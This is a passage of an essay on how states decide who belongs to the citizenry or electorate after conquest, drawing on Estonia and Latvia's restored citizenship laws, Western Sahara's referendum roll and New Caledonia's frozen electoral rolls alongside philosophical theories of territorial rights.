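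These cases show what it involves for a state to refuse the citizenry that a conquest produced, so they deserve close attention from anyone who thinks a just state must do so.

### An annexation that many states never recognised

In 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided eastern Europe between them, and the three Baltic states ended up on the Soviet side. In June 1940 the Soviet government gave each of them an ultimatum and then sent in troops. It staged elections with only approved candidates, and the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which admitted all three states in August. Germany occupied the region from 1941 until the Soviet army returned in 1944.

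The United States refused to recognise the annexation, and most Western states took a similar position for the next fifty years. Baltic diplomats kept working in Washington and London for governments that controlled no land. Mälksoo (2022), in *Illegal Annexation and State Continuity*, argues that because the annexation was illegal, the three states never ceased to exist in law. Under this doctrine of legal continuity, the Estonia of 1991 was the same state that the Soviet Union had seized. Most governments accepted this when they restored relations, but Russia did not.

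Mälksoo, who is Estonian, admits that the doctrine is partly a legal fiction and that some governments applied non-recognition inconsistently. Britain, for example, used the Baltic states' gold in 1967 to settle British claims against the Soviet Union, and had to make up for it after 1991. He also asks whether non-recognition achieved anything, since it had no tangible result for half a century and independence came only when the Soviet Union was collapsing. Non-recognition probably had more influence on what the Baltic states did next, because a restored state can claim that it already has citizens and doesn't have to decide, as a new state does, who the first ones are.

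### Who lived there by 1989

The Baltic nations lost about a fifth of their people to war, deportation and flight in the 1940s. Workers, soldiers and soldiers' families then moved in from the rest of the Soviet Union. Ethnic Estonians fell from 88% of Estonia's population in 1934 to 61.5% in 1989, and ethnic Latvians fell from 76% of Latvia's in 1935 to 52% in 1989. Lithuania received fewer migrants, arguably because its Communist Party had more Lithuanian nationalists, who resisted Moscow's settlement plans.

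Some of this migration was deliberate policy. Mälksoo describes how the Soviet authorities stopped evacuated Estonians from going home to the border city of Narva and gave the flats there to people from Russia. The migrants were mostly moving for work within what they had been taught was one country. Mälksoo thinks they were in a different position from Israeli settlers in the occupied territories, because their government had not told them how the Baltic republics came to belong to it. In 1989 only 14% of Russians in Estonia and 21% in Latvia knew the local language.

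### Two rules for three states

The dispute about who should decide began before independence. In 1989 Estonian volunteers began registering the citizens of the pre-war republic and their descendants, and in 1990 those people elected a Congress of Estonian Citizens. A similar congress met in Latvia. The leaders of both congresses argued that a Soviet-era settler's vote against independence could not count equally with a citizen's vote for it. The Soviet government wanted to protect opponents of independence instead, and its new secession law allowed a republic to leave only if two-thirds of all its eligible residents agreed.

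Estonia held a referendum in March 1991 in which nearly all adult residents could vote. About 78% voted for independence on a turnout of 83%, so roughly 64% of the whole electorate supported it, just short of the Soviet requirement for secession. By most estimates, a substantial minority of Russian speakers voted for independence.

Eleven months later Estonia put its 1938 citizenship law back into force, in the version of 16 June 1940, the day of the Soviet ultimatum. Citizenship depended on descent from a citizen of any ethnicity. Järve and Poleshchuk (2019), in *Report on Citizenship Law*, estimate that about 80,000 non-Estonians qualified. Ethnic Estonians whose families had arrived after 1940 did not, but they could naturalise without a language test until the law changed in 1995, and more than 25,000 did. The law also covered women who had married citizens, even in the Soviet period,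 which helped determine who could vote in 1992.

Latvia restored its pre-war citizenry in October 1991. Lithuania, by contrast, had passed a law in 1989 that let permanent residents take citizenship within two years without a language test, and about nine in ten did.

| | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the main ethnic group, 1989 | 61.5% | 52% | about 80% |
| Electorate in early 1991 | 1,144,309 | about 1.9 million | about 2.6 million |
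| Electorate at the first national vote under the new rule | 689,319 (1992) | about 1.2 million (1993) | little changed |
| Residents left without full citizenship of any state | about 500,000 | about 700,000 | few |
| Such residents now | nearly 60,000 | fewer than 200,000 | few |
| Support for limiting citizenship to pre-1940 citizens' descendants, 1993 survey | 44% | 52% | 12% |

In Estonia, 454,990 adults who could vote on independence in 1991 could not vote on the constitution in 1992 or in that September's parliamentary election, which elected only ethnic Estonians. Nobody could naturalise by the ordinary route before 30 March 1993, because the law required three years of residence, counted from March 1990 at the earliest. The restored citizenry had therefore settled the country's basic institutions before most of the excluded adults could become citizens.

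Lithuania made the same claim to legal continuity without a similar exclusion, which suggests that the claim didn't force Estonia and Latvia to exclude people. If a state survived annexation, its old citizens are still its citizens, but it can also add new ones. Järve and Poleshchuk quote an earlier study by Vello Pettai and Klara Hallik, who argue that the legal language made an ethnic struggle for political dominance look like a matter of international law. The 1993 survey fits this reading, since support for restricting citizenship was greatest where the main ethnic group was smallest.

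In Miller's terms, independence restored an earlier domain, and Estonia and Latvia separately chose to restore an earlier constituency as well. Independence alone was enough to reverse the annexation. The best argument for also restoring the constituency is that Soviet policy had changed the population, and automatic citizenship would have let that change shape the new constitution while Russian troops were still in the country. Lithuania could be generous with citizenship because the migrants there were never close to a majority. The argument has some force in Latvia, where ethnic Latvians were barely half the population, but it supports restricting the electorate for a few founding decisions much better than restricting it for a generation.

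### Getting in later

Estonia made naturalisation harder in 1995. The new law required five years' residence, added a test on the constitution, and introduced a more demanding language examination that included an essay. Naturalisations fell from 22,773 in 1996 to 8,124 in 1997. The residence requirement for new applicants later rose to eight years, although people who settled before July 1990 do not need to have held a residence permit for that long. Former professional soldiers of the Soviet army and their spouses generally cannot naturalise.

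Between 1992 and September 2019, 162,824 people became Estonian citizens by naturalisation. Fewer than half qualified under the general rules, with a language certificate or a diploma. Another 24,102 had an easier route because they had obtained certificates in 1990 for supporting the Congress of Estonian Citizens. This was a sensible way to treat people who had sided with the country, but it also rewarded them for backing a movement that wanted to keep most of their neighbours off the electoral roll.

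Latvia did not begin to naturalise people in large numbers until 1995, and at first it admitted them by age group, so some would have had to wait until the next decade to apply. Under international pressure, its parliament abolished this timetable, and Latvian citizens approved the change in a 1998 referendum in which the people waiting to naturalise could not vote.

According to Statistics Estonia's *1,360,745 people*, 82.2% of Estonia's residents have Estonian citizenship, 5.5% have Russian citizenship and 4.3% have undetermined citizenship, the official term for having none. The last group is much smaller than in 1992, when it had about 500,000 people, according to the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. It shrank partly through naturalisation, but many people also took Russian citizenship, left or died. In the early 1990s a former Estonian minister hoped that a third of the non-Estonians would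 become citizens, a third would stay as Russian citizens, and at least a third would leave.

In a survey described in ERR News' *Study*, 65% of those still stateless in Estonia wanted Estonian citizenship. Estonia used to let non-citizens vote in local elections, but in 2025 parliament amended the constitution to end this right for citizens of countries outside the European Union, and for stateless residents after that year's elections. Non-citizens in Latvia have never been able to vote in local elections.

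### What the migrants' children were owed

The United Nations, the Council of Europe, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe all criticised Estonia's citizenship policy. They mostly accepted that Estonia could restore its pre-war citizenry, but pressed it to admit other residents faster. Their criticism had the most effect on the treatment of children.

Under the 1995 law, a child born in Estonia to stateless parents was also stateless. Critics pointed out that Estonia had ratified two treaties that give every child the right to acquire a nationality. Some Estonian legislators replied that citizenship by place of birth would undermine the principle of citizenship by descent. In 1998 parliament partly gave way and allowed stateless parents to apply for citizenship on behalf of a child under fifteen who was born after February 1992. EuropeNow's *The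 EU's Citizenship Double Standard* calls it ironic that the reform made citizenship easier to get for the children but not for their parents. In 2013 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner recommended that such children become citizens automatically, and since 2016 they have. By December 2025 only 44 children in Estonia still had undetermined citizenship, according to UNHCR.

The children have by far the strongest claim among those excluded. Someone who moved to Tallinn at thirty had at least grown up somewhere else, even if that country no longer existed. A child born there in 1985 had not taken part in the annexation or chosen to benefit from it, and usually had no other home. But by 1992 the grandchild of an Estonian refugee, born in Toronto and unable to speak Estonian, had a better legal claim to vote than that child would have at eighteen. If the objection to conquest is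 that people should not lose their say because of a wrong done by others, it applies to the child born in Tallinn too.

A defender of the policy can reply that the child could learn Estonian and naturalise, and that no state owes citizenship to people who refuse to learn its language. This is a fair reply about adults who had years to prepare, but a much weaker one about a baby born stateless, and Estonia has in effect conceded the point.

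### Can good government cure an annexation?

Soviet rule in the Baltic states was wrong under almost any theory, because the Soviet government murdered or deported so many of the people it ruled. Philosophers disagree about cases in which a conqueror governs well.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons imagines that the United States moves its border several miles into Mexico, governs the new strip fairly and gives its inhabitants full citizenship. Most people think these Mexicans would still have a serious complaint. Simmons concludes in *Boundaries of Authority* (2016) that governing people well now does not make up for having incorporated them by force. Following John Locke, he argues that a state may rightfully rule only those who have consented to it, and only the land they brought with them. If someone takes that land unjustly, the claim to it passes to the owners' heirs and survives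 however often the land changes hands. Time does not cancel the claim, though other considerations may outweigh it.

This easily explains why the annexation of 1940 was wrong, and why it would have been wrong even if the Soviet Union had governed the Baltic states better than their own rulers did. That matters because all three were under authoritarian rule by then, Lithuania since 1926 and Estonia and Latvia since 1934. Theories that give territorial rights only to just states have trouble explaining why annexing such states is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* makes the same point about Morocco, which probably did not respect human rights before France colonised it. On a strict version of those theories, Morocco had no territorial rights for France to violate.

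But under Simmons's theory, far too many states would be illegitimate. The political theorist Anna Stilz, reviewing his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that hardly anyone has really consented to a state. On his view, an inhabitant of Liverpool who never agreed to British rule had the same complaint as the Empire's subjects in India, although the Indian complaint was plainly stronger. The theory also counts against the restored Baltic states, since in 1992 Estonia governed hundreds of thousands of people who had not consented to the new constitution and had no chance to vote against it.

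Stilz's own account starts from Immanuel Kant's view that people need a state to secure one another's freedom. A state may therefore force someone to belong only if this is necessary to protect the freedom of others. An anarchist who lives among other people can't opt out, because protecting those people's rights requires common laws, but the Mexicans can, because Americans would be just as free without ruling them. An unwilling minority should be allowed its own state if that state would be stable and at least minimally just. The Soviet Union did not need to rule Estonia to protect anyone's rights in Russia, so on this account Estonians had a claim to leave that did not depend on who had owned the land in 1940.

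Allen Buchanan, another American philosopher, relies more heavily on what a state does for its people. He holds that a state that secures basic justice has a right to the territory inside its existing borders. In *Land and Justice*, Nine objects that this is circular, because Buchanan's theory starts from the borders it is meant to justify. Nine proposes instead that a state earns its territory by creating justice there, much as Locke's farmer earns a field by working it. This gives a reason for the border, but a competent conqueror could earn territory the same way. The conqueror's success would also prove little, because the conqueror would not have let anyone else try.

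Buchanan avoids this result by making an exception for unjust annexation. In *Secession* (1991) he argues that a region may leave a state that took it unjustly. Tomasi, in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, considers this perhaps the strongest of Buchanan's arguments for secession, because it gives the region a claim to the land as well as a reason to leave. Buchanan sees such a secession as a rightful owner taking back stolen property, and his example is the Baltic republics.

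Buchanan applies the same argument to Bangladesh's secession from Pakistan, because the British Empire had conquered the region before Pakistan inherited it. But if a region can leave because an earlier empire conquered it, most regions of India could leave too, and so could much of Africa. Buchanan needs to limit how far back the exception applies, and he can't derive that limit from a theory about what states do now.

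### The conqueror who governs well

Buchanan and Stilz both add a condition about the past to theories that are mainly about the present. One of Stilz's four conditions for territorial rights, in *Nations, states, and territory*, is that the state is not a usurper. This correctly rules out a recent conqueror, but it leaves open when a usurper's successors stop being usurpers.

In *Territorial Jurisdiction*, Taylor tries to solve the problem while keeping functionalism, the view that a state's territorial rights depend only on how well it performs its moral functions. In the usual version, a state loses its rights if it falls below a threshold. A high threshold would permit a decent neighbour to annex any country whose government is somewhat unjust, while a low one would give a government that keeps order but oppresses its people a full right against outside interference.

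Taylor replaces the threshold with proportionality, as in self-defence. A person who threatens to slap you loses the right not to be pushed away, but not the right to life. A government that commits moderate injustices may lose its right not to face economic sanctions but keep its right not to be occupied. Annexing a mildly unjust state would therefore never be permissible, however well the annexing state might govern. This would have protected Estonia in 1940, even though it was authoritarian.

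That seems a real improvement, but it deals mainly with the moment of takeover. A conqueror might still take the territory and govern it well for sixty years. Taylor argues that functionalists can require an occupier to restore a country's independence and can take account of past injustice, and this may well be right. But if the occupier must leave because of how it arrived rather than how it governs, then the theory is somewhat closer to Simmons's view.

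A functionalist can also defend a legal ban on annexation without settling any of this. Real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, so a rule that forbids all of them does much more good than one with an exception for benevolent conquerors. Taylor accepts that this may justify the law, but thinks a theory should also explain what is wrong with a peaceful takeover that turns out well. For the Baltic states the legal argument is probably enough, since no government should be allowed to decide for itself that it would rule its neighbour better.

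Ypi's *Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights* describes the dilemma behind the dispute. Rights to territory can hardly depend on a clean history, for the reason Hume gave. But if they depend only on how well a state governs now, a people could take someone else's land and gain a right to it by founding a just state there.

### How far back?

In *Territorial boundaries and history* (2019), Stilz agrees with Simmons that a state can be just and still have no right to its borders, but argues that he makes borders depend "far too strongly" on the past. Her best example, in the earlier review, is Mercia, an English kingdom that Vikings conquered and settled more than a thousand years ago. If claims to land never expire, an amateur genealogist who proved Mercian descent would still be owed something, perhaps a symbolic plot or an apology. But the genealogist has no interest in restoring Mercia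 and is doing well without it.

Simmons can answer that the claim has shrunk to almost nothing because millions of other people now depend on the same land, but it is odd to think that any of it is left. Waldron's supersession thesis explains the case better, since a great many lives now depend on what replaced Mercia and none on Mercia itself.

The Baltic claim was different in almost every way that matters. In 1991 many people still remembered independence, and clerks could check who had been a citizen. Most residents wanted independence restored, and restoring it did not require anyone to move, although some nationalists argued that the settlers should leave. These facts seem more important than how many years had passed. An old claim that a community has kept alive, and that can be remedied with harm to few people, can be stronger than a much more recent claim that would require expelling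 a city's residents.

Somebody still has to choose a date, and the choice can matter a lot. Poland took Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, in 1920, and Lithuania regained it only in October 1939, when the Soviet Union handed it over after seizing it from Poland. Vilnius would therefore belong to a Lithuania restored to its borders of June 1940, but not to those of August 1939. Lithuania kept the city, and Poland confirmed the border in a 1994 treaty.

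Estonia and Latvia restored their citizenry from 1940 but not their borders. The Soviet government had transferred strips of both countries to Russia at the end of the war. Latvia gave up its claim in 2007, and Estonia signed treaties in 2005 and 2014 that would have done the same but did not take effect. A resident of Pechory, a Russian town that Estonia had lost, could claim Estonian citizenship if their grandparents had held it, while many people who had spent their whole lives in Tallinn could not. Restoring the old citizenry inside the new border therefore gave the vote to some people who would hardly feel the consequences and excluded others who would live with them.

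### The ban on conquest and Russia's war in Ukraine

International law sets its own limit on how far back to go. For most of history a state could gain good title to land by conquering it. *The Prohibition of Annexations and the Foundations of Modern International Law* defines the modern rule as a ban on acquiring the territory of another state, or of a recognised non-self-governing entity, by the threat or use of force. The rule developed over about two decades. Most of the world's governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, the United States refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1932, and the 1945 United Nations Charter prohibited force against any state's territorial integrity.

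Mälksoo places the decisive change between 1928 and 1945, a period that includes the Soviet annexations of 1940. When scholars from Hawaii asked him about the parallel with their own country, which the United States annexed in 1898, he concluded that the rule did not apply that far back.

Lawyers have a good reason to judge an act by the law of its time. But the 1928 date suited the established empires, which had already taken most of what they wanted. A government that treats 1928 as a moral starting point, rather than only a legal one, is open to the objection from conquest, because it accepts all land conquered earlier as lawful territory. The victors of 1945 also made exceptions for themselves. For example, the Soviet Union kept the German city of Königsberg, near Lithuania, which is now Kaliningrad in Russia.

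Still, the ban has probably prevented much harm, and Russia's attack on Ukraine is now its most serious test. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In September 2022 it declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although it did not fully control them. It justified both annexations with referendums held under military occupation, in which most residents who had fled could not take part. In 1991 most voters in each of these regions, including Crimea, had supported Ukraine's independence. The UN General Assembly condemned the 2022 annexations by 143 votes to 5, having rejected the annexation of Crimea by 100 to 11.

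The rule depends on powerful states being willing to defend it, and their willingness has become less certain. Bunk's *How It Became Wrong for Nations to Conquer Others* calls the United States a major proponent of the ban and notes that it has annexed no conquered territory since taking the Northern Mariana Islands in the Second World War. But in 2019 the United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, captured from Syria, and in 2025 American proposals for ending the war in Ukraine included recognising Russian control of Crimea. A ceasefire that leaves Russian troops where they are would not by itself breach the ban, since Western governments tolerated Soviet control of Estonia for fifty years without accepting that it was lawful. Formal recognition would go further, because it would give up the claim that the annexation was unlawful, which the Baltic states were able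 to use in 1991.

If Ukraine recovers Crimea, it will face the question Estonia faced about who belongs to the citizenry. Russia has given its passports to most of the people there, and large numbers of Russians have moved in since 2014. Ukrainian officials have said that those who came illegally would have to leave. The adults who moved have a weaker case than the Soviet migrants had, because they could easily have known that most of the world regarded Crimea as Ukrainian. Their children did not choose to move there, and the oldest of those born in Crimea since the annexation are now twelve.

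## Western Sahara and New Caledonia, where the electoral roll is disputed

Estonia and Latvia could write their own electoral rolls because by 1992 they governed themselves. A people still living under the state that took its land can usually hope for a referendum at most, and someone has to decide who can vote in it. The United Nations promised such a vote to the Sahrawis of Western Sahara, and France promised one to New Caledonia, where the indigenous Kanak people are a minority. UN officials spent most of the 1990s working out which Sahrawis could take part, and the vote never happened. New Caledonia voted three times, on a roll that left out recent arrivals. When the French government later tried to let some of those arrivals vote in local elections, riots broke out and 14 people died.

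### A census, a court and a march

Spain colonised Western Sahara, on the Atlantic coast south of Morocco, in 1884. In 1974 it announced a referendum on the territory's future and took a census, which counted about 74,000 Sahrawis of all ages. Many of them were nomads whose routes crossed the colonial borders.

Morocco and Mauritania both claimed Western Sahara, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. The Court answered in October 1975 that the territory had not been *terra nullius*, or land belonging to no one, when Spain arrived. It found that some of the tribes there had owed allegiance to the Moroccan sultan, but that this did not amount to sovereignty over the territory. It also found that these ties did not override the inhabitants' right to self-determination.

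Three weeks later Morocco sent about 350,000 civilians across the border in what it called the Green March, as allAfrica's *What Next for Western Sahara* recounts. Spain then handed the administration to Morocco and Mauritania. The Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, fought both until Mauritania gave up its share in 1979 and Morocco took it over. Tens of thousands of Sahrawis fled to camps near Tindouf in Algeria, where some 173,000 people now live. Most of the marchers went home, but other Moroccans settled in the territory, and they and their children probably outnumber the Sahrawis there today.

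In 1988 Morocco and the Polisario accepted a UN settlement plan, and a ceasefire followed in 1991. The Security Council set up a mission, MINURSO, to monitor the ceasefire and organise a referendum planned for January 1992. Voters would choose between independence and integration with Morocco.

### Who counted as a Sahrawi

The plan started from the 1974 census. This suited the Polisario, because Spain took it before the war and before the Moroccan settlers came. Morocco objected that the census had missed many nomads, as well as Sahrawis who had fled north from Spanish repression in the 1950s. This was a version of the objection from conquest, since the census counted only people on the Spanish side of a colonial border. But Morocco also stood to gain from a longer list. In 1991 it put forward about 120,000 more names and moved tens of thousands of people, whom it described as Sahrawis,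 into the territory.

At the end of that year the UN Secretary-General proposed five ways to qualify:

- being on the 1974 census list;
- having lived in the territory in 1974 as a member of a Saharan tribe, but having been missed by the census;
- being a parent or child of someone in either of those groups;
- having a Saharan father who was born in the territory;
- belonging to a tribe of the territory and having lived there for six years in a row, or twelve in all, before December 1974.

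These rules excluded ordinary Moroccan settlers but could include someone born in Casablanca whose father had been born in the territory. The Polisario took a long time to accept the rules. Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, reports that a Moroccan delegation said in 1998 that between 220,000 and 240,000 Sahrawis belonged on the roll. That is about three times the number of people the census had counted.

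Identification began in August 1994. Applicants came to a centre in person, where sheikhs from their tribal subgroup said whether they knew them while observers from both sides watched. The two sides even had to agree on which subgroups to start with and which sheikhs would help, according to a United Nations (1994) report. Few applicants had papers, so the process relied heavily on the sheikhs, who often contradicted each other. The work stopped in 1996 and resumed only after James Baker, a former American secretary of state, negotiated new agreements in 1997.

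The hardest dispute concerned three tribal groupings, most of whose applicants lived in Morocco or in the area it controlled. The Polisario thought few of these applicants had any real tie to the territory. According to a United Nations (1999) working paper, Morocco refused to help identify 603 members of the same groupings who lived in the Tindouf area and Mauritania. All 603 were in the 1974 census, so their claims were among the best documented.

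| | Applicants interviewed | Found eligible | Share eligible | Appeals filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tribal groups, July 1999 | 147,249 | 84,251 | 57% | about 79,000 |
| Three disputed groupings, January 2000 | 51,220 | 2,135 | 4% | 54,889 |
| Total | 198,469 | 86,386 | 44% | about 134,000 |

Nearly 99% of the appeals in the second round came from Morocco or the territory, and almost all were against exclusion. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends MINURSO Mandate Until 31 May* (2000), Morocco insisted on every rejected applicant's right to appeal and bring witnesses. It warned that there would be no referendum if anyone originating from the Sahara was denied a vote. The Polisario wanted strict limits on which appeals could go ahead. Hearing every appeal would have meant repeating much of the identification process. In May 2000, the United Nations' *Report of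 the Secretary-General on the situation concerning Western Sahara* (2000) described the prospects for a vote as "distant as ever". It also noted that the settlement plan had no means of enforcing the result.

The roll may not have been the only obstacle to a vote, or even the main one. In 2003 Baker proposed a few years of autonomy followed by a referendum open to anyone who had lived in the territory since the end of 1999, including a large number of Moroccan settlers. The Polisario accepted the proposal, but Morocco rejected it because independence was still on the ballot. The disputes over tribes and witnesses were real, but once Morocco had decided not to risk losing, probably no list would have led to a vote.

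### From a referendum to autonomy

Morocco has offered Western Sahara autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty since 2007. In October 2025, Security Council Resolution 2797 endorsed that offer as the basis for negotiations. It passed with 11 votes, while Russia, China and Pakistan abstained and Algeria did not vote. The resolution affirmed the right to self-determination but did not mention a referendum, according to an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that political expediency might override the Sahrawis' right to choose.

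A year later the United States proposed going further, by declaring autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the "only feasible solution" and removing the word "referendum" from the mission's name. The Straits Times' *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* quotes the American ambassador's argument that the vote had never taken place because of disagreements over who was eligible. This is true, but if a long dispute over the roll can cancel a referendum, the side that holds the land has good reason to prolong it.

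The American draft won 11 votes on 30 October 2026, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year got only three votes in favour, as Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports. MINURSO, the UN mission, therefore closed on 1 November after 35 years. The UN Secretary-General said its departure did not cancel the people's right to self-determination, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026). Morocco and the Polisario both welcomed the outcome, for opposite reasons. The ceasefire had already collapsed in 2020, and on 10 November the Polisario's leader declared a general mobilisation, as allAfrica's *Without UN Observers, Western Sahara Risks Military Escalation* reports.

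Autonomy would also require an electoral roll. Morocco's 2007 plan would put the terms of autonomy to a referendum of the "populations concerned" and create a regional parliament, with some members elected by the Sahrawi tribes and others by all residents. Somebody would still have to decide who belongs to the tribes, whether the refugees in Algeria can vote, and whether the settlers are among the populations concerned.

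The Polisario's 2007 proposal, which the Frente POLISARIO (2025) has since expanded, excluded the settlers from the vote on independence, though it allowed a Sahrawi state to grant them nationality if they applied. But the settlers would have to trust a promise from a state whose creation they had no vote on.

### How the Kanak people became a minority

France annexed New Caledonia, a group of islands in the Pacific east of Australia, in 1853. It sent more than 20,000 convicts there, gave land to settlers and freed prisoners, and confined the Kanak people to reserves. Disease and colonial wars reduced the Kanak population to under 30,000 by the 1920s. It later recovered, and in the mid-1950s Kanak people were still about half the inhabitants. But nickel mining drew workers from France and other French islands in the Pacific, and the Kanak share fell to 46% by 1969 and 41% by 2019.

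Most of these workers came for jobs, but some French officials had a political aim. In 1972 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that France could avoid an indigenous nationalist movement in the long run only if people from outside the Pacific became the majority. He called for mass immigration of French citizens. His letter is probably the best single piece of evidence for restricting the roll, because it shows a head of government planning to settle the independence question by changing who lived in New Caledonia.

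France held the first independence referendum in New Caledonia in 1987, open to anyone with three years' residence. The independence movement boycotted it, and 98% of those who voted chose to stay French. The next year a hostage crisis on the island of Ouvéa left more than twenty people dead. Supporters and opponents of independence then negotiated a truce with the French government, and in 1998 all three signed the Nouméa Accord, which provided for a gradual transfer of powers and up to three referendums.

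### Three rolls for one territory

Under the Accord, French citizens in New Caledonia vote in different elections depending on how long they have lived there. The general roll, for national and municipal elections, includes all registered French citizens. The referendum roll was mainly for people with long-standing ties to the territory, including those who had lived there for twenty years by the end of 2014. The provincial roll is for electing the three provincial assemblies, and these elections also determine who sits in New Caledonia's Congress.

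The provincial roll required ten years' residence. In 1999 France's Constitutional Council interpreted this to mean that newcomers could join after ten years. Independence supporters said they had not agreed to this, and in 2007 France amended its constitution to adopt their interpretation. Since then, people who arrived after November 1998 have been unable to qualify however long they stay, which is why New Caledonians call the roll "frozen".

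None of New Caledonia's three electoral rolls is limited to Kanak people. European families who settled generations ago qualify for all three, and Kanak voters were slightly under half of the referendum roll in 2018. The UN's voter eligibility rules for Western Sahara depended much more on tribe and descent.

| Referendum | Registered voters | For independence | Against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
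| 4 November 2018 | 174,165 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| 4 October 2020 | 180,799 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 85.7% |
| 12 December 2021 | 184,364 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 43.9% |

New Caledonia's referendum roll left out about one in six of the people on the general roll, most of whom would probably have voted to stay French. The side that wanted to stay won the first two referendums anyway, and its victories were harder to dismiss because its opponents had helped design the roll.

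The third referendum did not have the same authority. Covid-19 began to spread widely in New Caledonia in September 2021 and killed about 280 people, many of them Kanak. The independence parties asked for a delay because mourning customs made campaigning impossible. France kept the December date, and the parties boycotted the vote.

In 2021, 75,720 people voted against independence, more than the 71,533 who had voted for it in 2020. So even if everyone who voted for independence in 2020 had done so again, it would have lost narrowly. But more people on both sides would have turned out for a contested vote, so nobody can say what the result would have been. The French courts upheld the 2021 result, but the main independence coalition, the FLNKS, does not accept it.

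### The fight over the provincial roll

The French government held that three votes against independence had completed the process. In 2024 it proposed adding about 25,000 people to the provincial roll by admitting everyone with ten years' residence. Riots began in May as the National Assembly was about to approve the change. They caused 14 deaths and more than €2 billion of damage, as Decloitre (2026) reports in *French Senate endorses change to New Caledonia’s ‘frozen’ electoral roll*. The government dropped the proposal.

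In July 2025 negotiators meeting at Bougival, near Paris, produced a draft under which New Caledonia would become a state within the French Republic, with its own nationality. France would keep control of defence, policing, the courts and the currency, at least at first. The draft would also have opened the electoral roll to more long-term residents. Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) stresses that the signatories had agreed only to present the draft to their supporters. The FLNKS rejected the draft, then boycotted the talks in January 2026 that added a supplementary text. On 2 April the National Assembly voted 190 to 107 for a motion from the Kanak deputy Emmanuel Tjibaou to reject the constitutional bill without debate.

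Parliament then made a smaller change in May 2026, admitting to the roll people who were born in New Caledonia but did not otherwise qualify. It refused to admit about 1,700 spouses and civil partners of qualified voters. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on the grounds that birth in the territory shows lasting attachment to it, and added that the law reduced the exceptions to equal suffrage, according to Decloitre's *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll*.

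The change put 10,519 people on the roll in time for the provincial elections of 28 June. In Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026), one of them describes shouting for joy on seeing their name there. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026) puts the final roll at 192,584 names, which left about 25,000 people on the general roll still unable to vote. Sonia Backès, a leader of the pro-French camp, called this "democratically unacceptable". Tjibaou objected to changing the roll at all "without the agreement of the colonised people".

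### The case for a restricted roll

If a state takes a territory, later promises its people a vote on independence, and lets everyone living there on the day vote, it can win by moving enough people in. The result would be very weak evidence of whether the people it took the territory from accept its rule. Messmer's letter and Morocco's transfers of 1991 show that governments do think this way, and in 1980 the UN General Assembly called on states to prevent the systematic settlement of colonial territories.

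The argument does not depend on the migrants having done anything wrong. A nurse who moved from Lyon to Nouméa in 2005 could have found out before she left that the territory's future was still under negotiation, so it is reasonable to ask her to leave the decision about independence to people who were there before her. She can still vote in French parliamentary elections, where Kanak voters are a tiny minority.

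Two human-rights bodies have accepted reasoning of this kind. In *Gillot v. France* (2002), French citizens who could not vote under the referendum rules complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee found no violation. It accepted that a vote on self-determination could be limited to people with sufficiently strong ties to the territory, and that ten or twenty years' residence was a reasonable test of those ties. But it approved such long periods only because the votes were on self-determination.

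*Py v. France* (2005) was about the provincial roll. Py, an academic from mainland France, had moved to New Caledonia in the 1990s and could not vote for its Congress because he had not lived there for ten years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him, mainly because New Caledonia was in a transitional period that might end in full sovereignty and because the residence rule had helped to end a bloody conflict. The Court treated these as special local conditions, so its judgment gives little support to a ten-year rule in an ordinary region of Europe.

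Both rulings came before the freeze of 2007. Py had to wait ten years, whereas someone who arrived in January 1999 has now lived in New Caledonia for more than 27 years and missed five provincial elections. Decloitre writes in *New Caledonia provincial elections set for June* that Backès has mentioned plans to take the exclusions back to the European Court. The Court would have to decide whether the transition continues after three referendums, and whether a permanent exclusion can be part of a transitional arrangement. The independence parties can fairly answer that the transition isn't over, because nobody has agreed what should replace it. But a restriction that both bodies justified as part of a process becomes harder to defend the longer that process continues with no foreseeable end.

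### The case against it

The nurse from Lyon pays taxes that the Congress sets and works under its labour laws, so under the all-subjected principle she should be able to vote in its elections. Her exclusion was easy to justify in 2006, when she had been in New Caledonia for a year, but it is much harder to justify twenty years later, when she may have children at school and no plans to leave.

The restriction also penalizes individuals for what a government did. Messmer and his successors encouraged migration to strengthen France's hold on the islands, but the rule takes the vote from teachers and mechanics who may never have heard of Messmer. The number of people excluded is growing. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, told the Senate that the rule had once kept out about 8% of voters and by 2026 was keeping out 17%.

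These objections are much stronger against the provincial roll than against the referendum roll. Independence referendums are rare and their results may be irreversible, so it matters a great deal that the colonising power cannot pack the electorate. A provincial election decides who runs the schools and hospitals for the next five years, and voters can correct mistakes at the next one.

The FLNKS replies that provincial elections are also part of decolonisation. This is partly right, because the parties measure their strength in the Congress before they negotiate, and under the Accord a third of its members could call the second and third referendums. If 25,000 mostly pro-French voters joined the roll, the independence parties would probably enter the next negotiation with fewer seats. That would be a reason to protect the Congress's powers over decolonisation, for example by requiring both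 camps to consent to any change of status, but it does not seem a good enough reason to deny long-term residents a vote on everything else the Congress does.

### A remedy needs a membership rule

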